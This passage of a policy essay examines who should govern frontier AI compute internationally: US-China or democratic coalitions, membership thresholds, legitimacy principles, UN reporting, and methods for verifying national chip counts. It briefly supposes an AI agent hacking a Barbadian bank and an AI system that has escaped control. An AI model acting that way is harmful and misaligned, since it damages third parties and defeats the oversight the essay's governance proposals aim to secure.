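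Americans disagree about whether a larger lead would make an agreement easier. Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But when the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "always larger". If so, no lead would make the United States feel safe enough to accept a limit, and China would have no reason to wait for it to do so.

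### A US-China core or a coalition of democracies

Barrett's distinction supports a US-China core if one developer can cause a disaster, because a club that excludes China leaves out the second-largest holder of compute and the companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. Export controls cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and only the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights in the first place. China could also refuse to supply third countries with the Huawei chips that might replace Nvidia's, which would make it harder for those countries to avoid the rules.

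Supporters add that a joint limit would remove the most common objection to slowing down, that China would carry on. Pause AI, a campaign group quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, wants an international pause under a treaty that includes China. It argues that China should want such a treaty if other countries really stop and someone can enforce it. That condition is hard to meet, because the US and Chinese governments would each have to believe they could catch the other cheating, and neither now publishes a count of its compute.

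The alternative is a coalition of democracies with the supplier states as members. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no democracy can build enough AI infrastructure alone, and that a group could combine its members' land, electricity, money and supply chains. Such a coalition would include TSMC, ASML and the main memory makers, as well as nearly three-quarters of the world's compute. Its members have fewer conflicts with each other than the United States has with China, and they could start without waiting for China.

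The coalition could also restrain its own companies without a deal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this gives it room to slow down. It also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American developers each had a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project using all of China's. By the method used for the table above, the American lead would fall from about ten months to about four.

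Anthropic also wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, so that democracies keep their advantage. It competes with Chinese developers and would profit if they fell behind, though that does not make its argument wrong. A more serious weakness is that such a coalition exists partly to win a race, so members that want to stay ahead have a reason to keep their own safety rules light, just as large emitters had a reason to be lenient with themselves.

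The coalition would also leave out some countries that matter for enforcement. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, is among the fastest places to build data centers, and Malaysia hosts most of the compute that Chinese companies seem to rent in Southeast Asia. The coalition could control the chips those countries receive, but it would need their officials to inspect the data centers.

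The two designs can be combined, since the United States could lead a coalition and negotiate with China at the same time. But the coalition's main source of power, its control of chips, is also the most valuable thing it could offer China. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States made such an exchange by letting Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies, its advantage in compute would fall from a peak of seven to one in 2027 to between three and five to one by 2030. With strict enforcement instead, the advantage would be 12 to one in 2027 and between five and 17 to one by 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China learns to make for itself.

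So strict controls might leave the United States with the same five-to-one advantage in 2030 as a generous deal would, if China's chipmakers did well under the controls and badly under the deal. A deal to rent computing power to China would also be easier to enforce than a deal to sell it chips, because cloud companies could cut off Chinese customers as soon as Beijing broke its promises. Beijing might refuse to depend on rented computing power for that reason.

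## Who should have a seat, and by what membership rule

The American rule on rented chips determines who may use many data centres in Malaysia, although Malaysians had no vote on it. Control over the chip supply makes such rules possible, but it does not show that the countries with most of the compute have a right to make them. Similarly, a dam's owner can control how much water reaches the farms downstream, but few people would say that owning the dam gives him the right to do so.

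### The all-affected principle

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Goodin, is the best-known modern defence of the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Goodin began with the problem that a group cannot decide by voting who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Countries usually settle the matter by birth and territory. Goodin argued that these are rough stand-ins for whether people affect each other's interests, as neighbours do. If that is why neighbours share a vote, distant people whose interests are also at stake should have one too.

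It is hard to give a vote to everyone a decision affects, because who is affected can depend on the result. Suppose the United States and China vote on whether to pay for a computing centre in Kenya. If they vote yes, the decision affects Kenyans, who should have had a vote. If they vote no, life in Kenya goes on as before, and Kenyans seem to have had no claim to a vote. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until after the count, and the result would depend on who had voted. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.

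If everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, almost everyone should vote on almost every question. Danish farm subsidies slightly change the price of Brazilian soya, so Brazilians would get a vote on the Danish budget. Goodin accepted this implication in theory. If including everyone is impractical, he argued, a smaller group should have fewer powers, so that its decisions fall mainly on its own members. Critics reply that a principle that includes everyone cannot separate one group of voters from another, which was its original purpose.

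One way to rescue the all-affected principle is to count only people whose interests a decision significantly affects, as the political scientist Robert Dahl did. Another is to weight the votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives a person's vote more weight the more a decision affects her relative to others. They also discuss Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let each person divide it among decisions. If states voted that way, Barbados could use most of its votes on who pays for AI attacks and none on chip tariffs.

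Weighting votes by stake suits climate change fairly well, because scientists can estimate which countries will lose land or harvests, but it is harder to apply to AI. A limit on training runs could cost an American developer's shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars while lowering everyone else's risk of a disaster by an amount nobody can measure. A committee that measured stakes in money would give most of the votes back to the compute holders. To avoid that, its members would have to agree in advance that safety counts for more than profit.

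A narrower standard gives a say only to people whom a decision coerces. Under that standard, outsiders would have a strong claim to a say in export controls but little claim to a say in a club that restrained only its own developers.

Outsiders can also have protection without a vote. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted her government to buy a model only if it came with a "kill switch" to cut it off in an emergency. Compensation could work if a court could enforce it against a foreign company. The switch would protect Barbados from a service it had bought but not from an attack launched elsewhere.

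### Cause, ability and consent

Defenders of small clubs rarely rely on the all-affected principle, which counts against such clubs. They usually argue that members cause the problem, that members can solve it, or that everyone else accepts the arrangement.

| Ground for a seat | Emitters | Compute holders |
|---|---|---|
| Members cause the harm | Strong, because every tonne adds to warming | Weak, because the harm depends on what the chips do |
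| Members can prevent it | Mostly the same countries | Also the countries that supply the hardware |
| Outsiders consent | UN parties later adopted some of the forum's work | No universal body has given approval |

A country that causes harm has a duty to stop, but that duty doesn't give it authority over the remedy. A factory that poisons a river has to help clean it up, but nobody would let it write the water standard alone. The case for basing seats on harm is weaker still for compute, because many chips do low-risk work such as choosing advertisements. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not only in the few laboratories at the frontier. If causing harm earned a seat, a country whose companies used AI carelessly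 could qualify without owning a large cluster.

The ability to prevent harm is a better argument for a compute club, but it leads to more than two members. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, each a position that a country can occupy. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four on its soil, including chip testing and packaging. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control. A club that invited countries because they could stop dangerous AI would therefore have to examine their laws as well as their factories.

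Taiwan has the strongest claim on this ground and would be the hardest to seat, because China does not accept it as a state. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory. A compute club that included China could do something similar if Beijing agreed.

Under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. A club can get around this by controlling its own exports, which other countries depend on. It can also ask outsiders to sign up later. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets.

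Making access to advanced chips depend on accepting a compute club's terms would bring in more signatures, but each would be weaker evidence of consent. The more power a club has over outsiders, the less their agreement shows that they consider it legitimate. Governments joined the initiatives of the emitters' forum freely because a country that ignored the forum lost nothing, whereas a country that refused a compute club's terms could lose its supply of advanced chips.

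### How many people the members would represent

The United States and China together have about 21% of the world's people, by UN estimates for 2025. By the same estimates, the G20 has about 61% without the African Union and nearly 80% with it, although its share is often given as two-thirds. The table also shows how many UN member states each group includes, counting the EU's 27 members separately.

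| Group | Seats | Coverage | World's people | UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | 82% of compute | 21% | 1% |
| G20 without the African Union | 20 | 76% of emissions | 61% | 22% |
| United States, China, India and EU | 4 | at least 82% of compute | 45% | 16% |
| The same four with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 8 | at least 82% of compute | 57% | 18% |

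Each seat in the compute club covers an average of 41% of frontier AI compute, while each G20 seat covers an average of just under 4% of greenhouse gas emissions. The greater concentration of compute makes a very small club possible, but such a club leaves out almost four-fifths of humanity. The United States has 72% of the compute and 4% of the world's population.

A small club can represent many people if it does not choose all its members by their compute. Adding India and the EU to the United States and China more than doubles the share of the world's population represented, and a club of eight can come close to the G20's share. A coalition of democracies might represent fewer people than the United States and China do. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have about 14% of the world's people, or 32% with India.

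Population is an imperfect measure of representation, because a government may not speak for its citizens. The two-member club covers 21 percent of the world's population, but 17 of those percentage points come from China, whose people cannot vote their leaders out. A rule based on population would also do nothing for small states such as Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants and would always need a regional seat or a universal forum to be heard.

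### Three membership thresholds

A club could avoid arguments over invitations by publishing a membership threshold. The threshold could be based on share of world compute, absolute number of H100-equivalents, or a record of large training runs, and each would produce a different list of members.

If membership required 5% of world compute by location, the United States and China would qualify. At most three others could, because all other countries together have only 18%. The EU might qualify if it counted as a single holder. The result also depends on whether compute is counted by location or ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5%, so with a 6% ownership threshold, China would qualify only if its smuggled chips counted.

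Membership can also depend on whether the rule counts compute by location or by user. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. Counting by user would raise a Chinese share of 10% to 12.5% and reduce the host countries' combined share by 2.5 percentage points. Malaysia could therefore lose a seat it would have had under a count by location.

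A share threshold keeps its meaning as the world's stock of compute grows, but members have to expand as fast as the world does to keep their share. If a country starts with 10% and doubles its compute every year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, its share falls to 8% after one year and about 4% after four. It would then lose its seat despite having sixteen times as much compute as it started with.

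An absolute threshold has the reverse problem. One million H100e was about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The next table assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that countries other than the United States and China keep 18% of it.

| Date | World stock (H100e) | One million as a share | Most other countries that could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 5% | 3 |
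| End of 2026 | 50 million | 2% | 9 |
| End of 2027 | 125 million | 0.8% | 22 |

The last column is an upper limit, calculated as if each of those countries had exactly enough. A country that holds a steady 0.5% of world compute would pass one million H100e in mid-2028. Growth could also be faster. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put it at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. At that rate, one million H100e would be less than 0.5% of world compute by the end of 2027.

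Thresholds for the size of a single site become outdated even faster. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, so a club that required one site of that size would have had only one possible member. Colossus 2 is now more than ten times as large. Negotiators could tie a threshold to the world's total or to the largest site, but they would need to agree on those figures every year.

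A club could instead admit countries whose developers have trained very large models. The United States would qualify under any sensible threshold, since about 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years came from there, according to a policy analysis cited by the bank MUFG (2026). If Epoch AI's growth trend holds, the largest American runs would approach 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. If Chinese runs are a sixteenth of that size, they would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

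| Membership rule | Clearly in | Possibly in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of world compute, by location | United States, China | At most three others |
| 6% of world compute, by owner | United States | China if smuggled chips count, and a few others |
| One million H100e by location, end of 2027 | United States, China | At most 22 others |
| A training run above 10^26 FLOP | United States | China |
| A training run above 10^25 FLOP | United States, China | France |

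France is on the list because outside estimates of the training compute for Large 2, a 2024 model from the French developer Mistral, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. That threshold made sense when only a few models had passed it, but it is now low because training compute has grown.

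### The price of a seat

A club that awards seats for compute gives governments another reason to build compute. The strength of that incentive depends on what a seat costs. Epoch AI estimates that the site Anthropic uses in Indiana has about 700,000 H100e and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. At that price, a country starting from nothing would pay $50 billion for one million H100e and $125 billion for 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

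No government would spend that much just for a seat. But one that already had 800,000 H100e might well build the rest sooner to qualify, and a member close to the threshold would resist any agreement that required it to shut down chips.

A record of training runs would be much cheaper to acquire. About 40,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost around $175 million. Governments seeking a seat would be paying for the kind of activity the club was supposed to restrain, and they could use chips in another country.

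The emitters' forum did not have this problem, because its host chose the members and no country would have raised its emissions to get an invitation. A published emissions threshold would still have created a smaller version of the problem, since a country that cut its emissions far enough would have lost its seat.

Negotiators could set the cut-off date in the past, so that no country could gain a seat by building more compute. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no later test can earn it. This rule created a permanent hierarchy, and India, which tested a device in 1974, has never joined, arguing that the treaty discriminates. A compute club with a cut-off at the end of 2025 would invite the same complaint from any country that built its first large data centres afterwards.

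A better rule might be to admit any country that is above a low compute threshold and accepts the club's duties, such as opening its data centres to inspection. Building more chips would then bring more obligations instead of more influence. But countries could stay out to avoid the duties unless membership also gave them something valuable, such as easier access to chips.

### A closed club

Even a good membership threshold doesn't settle how much power outsiders should have. In the most exclusive design, they have none. In an earlier version of his paper on climate clubs, Falkner (2015) cites Anthony Brenton, a former British diplomat who wanted a few "Climate Great Powers" to look for bargains that larger talks could not reach. The equivalent for AI is a pact between the United States and China. Its supporters' best argument is that two governments can respond to a dangerous model faster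 than nearly 200 can.

Opponents of small clubs point to what weak countries have gained in universal talks. *The power of the process*, from the British environment and development institute IIED, credits years of UN negotiation for the 2022 agreement to set up a fund for climate losses in vulnerable countries. At the 2025 UN climate conference, the least developed countries proposed tripling the money for adaptation, and other groups took up the idea. Neither proposal would likely have started in a meeting of large emitters.

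Supporters of a closed club can answer that the same talks failed to prevent the damage the fund is meant to pay for. That is a fair reply if the club would have done better, but the emitters' forum did not. A closed club is easiest to defend for narrow, urgent tasks, such as warning about an AI system that has escaped control, and hardest when it divides up benefits. Small groups became popular after Copenhagen, but reconciling them with growing demands for legitimacy would be hard and necessary, according to *The legitimacy of multilateral climate governance* (2012).

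### Elected and regional seats

Eckersley's alternative, which she calls inclusive minilateralism, keeps the group small but changes who is in it. Her council would include the countries most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it, so no single criterion would decide membership.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a similar principle for decades. The outgoing board gives 13 of the board's 35 seats to members with the most advanced nuclear technology, including the leading country in any region that would otherwise get none of these seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22, with a set number from each region.

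A compute council could be smaller, with permanent seats for the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea, and one elected seat for each of the UN's five regional groups. If all ten members had vetoes and each was independently 95% likely to accept a draft, the chance of agreement would be 60%, compared with 90% for the United States and China alone. If only those two had vetoes and the other eight decided by majority, the chance would be about 90%. The eight could still block a proposal that most of them disliked. Elected seats therefore need not slow a club down much, provided their holders don't have individual vetoes.

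The two largest holders would probably object to giving others a vote over their own companies. Some developing countries might object that a single representative cannot speak for more than fifty African states.

The most vulnerable countries would also be difficult to identify. Climate negotiators have recognised groups of small island and least developed states, but there is no agreed list for AI. The ability to handle cyberattacks could be one indicator. *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, on the news site HeadTopics, reports that Gill cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most must have no such team.

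The choice of members would change the agenda as well as the votes. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that developed and developing countries differ sharply over what makes AI dangerous. At Bridgetown, one of the two roundtables dealt with access and language. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Two governments whose companies build models mainly for English and Chinese speakers have little reason to put these problems first.

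### A club that reports to the UN

A third design would let the compute holders negotiate among themselves but require them to explain their decisions to everyone else. The UN already has two bodies that could receive these explanations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, which covers subjects from security to child safety, on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Days later, governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

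The club might tell the panel each year how much compute its members hold, what serious incidents they have had and which tests their newest models passed. The panel would assess the evidence, and any government could question the club at the Dialogue, which meets again in New York in May 2027. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, already recommends using the panel's work to structure that meeting.

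Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. At Bridgetown he asked governments to begin work on a common framework for managing AI risks, and he wants it within a year, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Finland and Norway want to go further and have proposed common safety protocols, risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. HeadTopics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed their call.

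The main obstacle is that the two largest holders of compute, the United States and China, may not take part. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either after the summit. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries that voted in the General Assembly against the panel's membership. Companies and armed forces would resist publishing details of their compute, and a government could send an empty report without penalty.

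The panel's independence could also suffer. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political acceptance, and decline if they lose the balance between the two. Reviewing reports from two rival powers would put that balance at risk every year.

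Supporters can reply that accountability often starts out weak. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that Britain's Reform Acts, which widened the vote, came very late in its move to democracy. Earlier steps limited the ruler's arbitrary power and made him answer to a few other people, whose number later grew. A duty to report would be a similar early step. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because English kings needed the barons' money and soldiers, and the United States needs much less from most of the countries that would question it.

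### A club with an expiry date

Compute shares change quickly, which is a reason to give the club an expiry date. If other countries could match today's frontier models within a few years, a club chosen by today's compute holdings would soon exclude countries that matter. Its founders could set it up for, say, four years and require a new decision to extend it. Governments facing a sudden danger could then act without first settling who should make the rules on AI permanently.

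Critics of this design can cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. In the IPS Journal article, a former OECD official and G20 negotiator praises it as proof that governments can set up a new body quickly. The task force began with a limited mandate, which its members kept renewing until they made it open-ended in 2019. It has about 40 members, but its standards apply in more than 200 jurisdictions, and countries on its lists of poor performers find it harder to do business with foreign banks.

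Who decides whether to renew a compute club matters more than its expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which all its parties had to decide whether to extend it. That gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage in 1995, when they obtained new promises on disarmament and a stronger review process in return for an indefinite extension. They have had no comparable opportunity since. An expiry date protects outsiders only if they can vote on each renewal and the club ends when a vote fails.

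## Building an agreed international count of compute

A membership threshold, a cap on training runs or a reporting requirement would work only with compute figures that rival governments accept. Outside estimates such as ChinaTalk's total for China are too rough for that. Governments would have to produce the figures themselves and let others check them, as they already do for greenhouse gases.

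### How governments check each other's emissions figures

Under rules that the Paris Agreement's parties adopted in 2018, each country submits a transparency report every two years, containing its national greenhouse gas inventory and describing its progress towards its pledge. Countries must follow the IPCC's 2006 guidelines and use the same hundred-year multipliers to convert gases into CO2e. They must also estimate the uncertainty of their figures and recalculate earlier years when they change their method, so that the trend stays comparable. Developing countries that lack staff or data can follow looser versions of some rules.

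A team of technical experts then reviews the report. Governments nominate the experts, the UN climate secretariat chooses a team from both developed and developing countries, and nobody reviews their own country. The team checks the report against the rules, questions the officials who wrote it and publishes recommendations. Some teams visit the country, but they meet statisticians and do not measure emissions themselves. The agreement requires the process to be non-intrusive and non-punitive, and reviewers may not judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough.

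Reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for developed countries and let them trade emission allowances. In 2008 the protocol's compliance committee suspended Greece from the trading system for several months because Greece had no adequate system for compiling its emissions inventory. Because allowances could be sold, countries could have profited from false figures. They could also gain from misreporting compute if their totals decided whether they could join a club or how many chips they could buy, so reviewers of a compute count would need the power to do more than make recommendations.

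### Why compute is easier to count than emissions, and why it is harder

Emissions come from billions of engines, boilers and animals. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, and each chip has a serial number. Factory records would also give inspectors a world total to compare with countries' declarations:

undeclared compute = compute made − compute retired − compute declared

Nuclear inspectors do a similar sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the gap "material unaccounted for". The chip sum cannot show which country has the missing chips. If the world's stock reached 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, a 2% error in the factory total could create a gap of 1 million H100e even if nobody had hidden a chip.

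The United States and China could set rules for themselves as a club of two, but their count would also need many more countries. If only those two declared their compute, the 18% of world compute in other countries would leave a gap of 9 million H100e. Inspectors could not tell whether either country had left out a few hundred thousand H100e.

Military use makes compute harder to count than emissions. Armed forces cause a small share of most countries' emissions, so gaps in their reporting barely change the total, but military compute may be what rivals most want to know about. Rented chips are also hard to track because their users can change from one week to the next. Companies guard their chip numbers more closely than their fuel bills because others could use the numbers to infer their plans.

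Compute figures also go out of date much faster than emissions figures. At the current growth rate, a two-year-old count would cover only 16% of today's stock, and a six-month-old count only 63%.

An agreed count would take seven steps.

| Step | Who holds the information | Cost in secrecy | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a unit and a counting basis | Chip designers | Almost none | Rated speed differs from useful speed |
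| Register new chips at the factory | Chipmakers and packaging companies | Reveals each designer's output | Omits chips made earlier |
| Record sales and transfers | Exporters, server builders, resellers, cloud companies | Reveals customers and contracts | Unreported resales and rentals |
| Declare large data centres | Owners and governments | Reveals locations, perhaps military ones | Omits small sites |
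| Compare with outside evidence | Customs offices, grid operators, satellite companies | Moderate for customs and grid data | Wide margins |
| Visit sites | Site operators | Highest, because outsiders see the equipment | Omits sites that nobody declared |
| Remove retired chips | Owners and recyclers | Little | Late or false reports of failure |

### Registering chips at the factory

Governments would argue less about the unit of compute if the register stored facts such as each chip's model, serial number, location, owner and main user. Statisticians could then convert models into H100e with an agreed table and total the results by location, owner or user. If a government disputed the conversion rate for Huawei's chips, statisticians could recalculate the totals without a new count.

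The OECD has worked on common definitions for national planning. Its 2023 report, *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence*, urged governments to compare the compute they have with what their AI plans require. This work assumes that governments want accurate figures for their own use, while verification researchers allow for the possibility that some governments will lie.

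*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a chip register as part of a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. A group of governments would count chips at the factories and follow the silicon wafers to the companies that cut and package them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with the precision needed for efficient AI training. If any wafers disappeared, the last company to hold them would be responsible. A directory would list each chip's final buyer, and owners would report later resales and losses.

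The plan assumes that no country can build an advanced chip factory without others noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to remain true for the next few years. Memory sales could be used to check the factories' figures, because only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale and each B200 needs eight stacks of it. For example, eight million stacks are enough for at most a million B200s.

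Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent inspections there. IAEA inspectors have kept working in Taiwan since its government lost China's UN seat in 1971, even though the agency does not treat Taiwan as a state.

Chips made before the register began would soon become a small share of the total. At the current growth rate, their share of all compute ever delivered would fall to 40% after one year and 6% after three. But if the register began at the end of 2026, they would still amount to about 50 million H100e, or 250 times as much as Colossus had in early 2025. Owners would have to declare them, and Shavit warned that governments might not be able to locate some of them.

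### Following chips after the sale

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through a few large distributors, which supply a much larger number of small resellers. American exporters already file the details of each shipment with their government, which keeps them confidential.

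Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and auditors would need foreign governments' help to see foreign companies' records. American licence records show how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many it still has.

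An international register could require the buyer and the seller to report each transfer separately. A mismatch would show that one had made a mistake or lied, just as a difference between two countries' trade records does. The register would not reveal a sale that both concealed. Cloud companies would also have to name customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, or nobody could count compute by user.

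### Declaring large data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that what companies declare is accurate and within the rules, and checking that they have not left anything out. Companies would declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. Declarations of use would be very sensitive because they would include model weights and training code. A count of national compute needs little beyond declarations of ownership, which are less sensitive.

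A list of data centres could still help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite this risk. Negotiators could let each government declare its military compute as a single total, without locations. Other countries could check that total only against factory and sales records, so it would be the least reliable part of the count.

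Proposals differ widely on how large a data centre must be before its owner has to declare it. Baker and colleagues focus on clusters of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, one of which would require monitoring starting at 16 H100s and another licences starting at about 1,000.

A lower size threshold would require more data centres to be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100e, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these did not specialise in AI, so there would have been fewer declarations than data centres, but many more data centres have been built since.

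Two governments could report independently on some sites. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, and eight where all of it was Chinese. The host country could declare a site run by one of these operators, and the operator's home country could confirm the figure. The register would have to credit each site to only one country to avoid counting the same chips twice.

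### Comparing declarations with outside evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect undeclared data centres and training runs. Governments could use five of them without another country's permission: satellite images and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. Three more involve inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two rely on features built into chips. The paper identifies at least one way a government could evade each method, so it recommends combining several to cover one another's gaps.

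Customs data can show that a country imports far more chips than its declared sites could hold, but they miss chips that the country makes itself. Electricity records cover both imported and domestic chips, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

Satellites can find large sites much more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four is a very small number, and the researchers acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis. But the limit makes physical sense, because a site with 10,000 H100e needs unusually large cooling equipment, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a supermarket.

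Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and rely more on information from people. A large AI project involves hundreds of employees, any of whom could report a violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informers, and AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a project.

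Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones, although hidden chips become harder to deal with as the threshold falls. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors under an agreement would very probably know about all large clusters but might miss small secret ones. Missing a few small sites would barely change a count of national shares but could matter a great deal to a club trying to stop a single dangerous project.

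### Visiting the sites

Inspectors could start work with today's technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready.

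Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a share q of the declared chips does not exist and inspectors check n serial numbers at random,

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Declared chips that are missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are almost the same for a country with 100,000 chips as for one with 10 million. Checking 299 chips a year in each of 100 countries would take about 30 inspectors, if each could examine 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes. The work would take longer if inspectors had to travel to many sites.

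Finding out what chips have been doing takes far more work. In Shavit's system, every chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and inspectors would look for records from prohibited runs. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, would require 232,000 chip inspections a year and 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

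The calculation assumed a world stock of 30 million H100e. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock, so 50 million H100e would require about 390 inspectors. If governments cared only about runs above 10^26 FLOP, about 40 inspectors would be enough. The method also depends on security features that many older chips lack.

Inspectors also have to make sure that the equipment is real. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers used non-working copies of servers to deceive inspectors. They recommend that inspectors test whether machines work, in addition to reading their labels.

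Companies that do not want inspectors in their data centres could send selected chips to the inspectors instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. An international count would need neutral offices, since few governments would want to send their chips to an American embassy.

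A trusted server could also check a chip's location remotely by sending a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and report that Nvidia is developing such a system. This method would not cover chips in transit or storage, and a skilled adversary could interfere with it. China would also have little reason to trust readings from Nvidia's own servers.

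Even perfect inspections of declared sites would miss undeclared compute. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency now considers all the information it has about a country, and a compute agency would have to do the same.

### Removing retired chips

Owners would have to report failed and scrapped chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The study is small, and chips that run harder may fail more often.

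Even this low rate could cause false alarms. If a register was a year out of date, a random sample of 299 chips would have a 74% chance of including at least one that the owner had already replaced. Inspectors would therefore need recent repair records before treating a missing chip as evidence of cheating. A government could also report working chips as scrap, so owners might have to hand over the scrapped chips.

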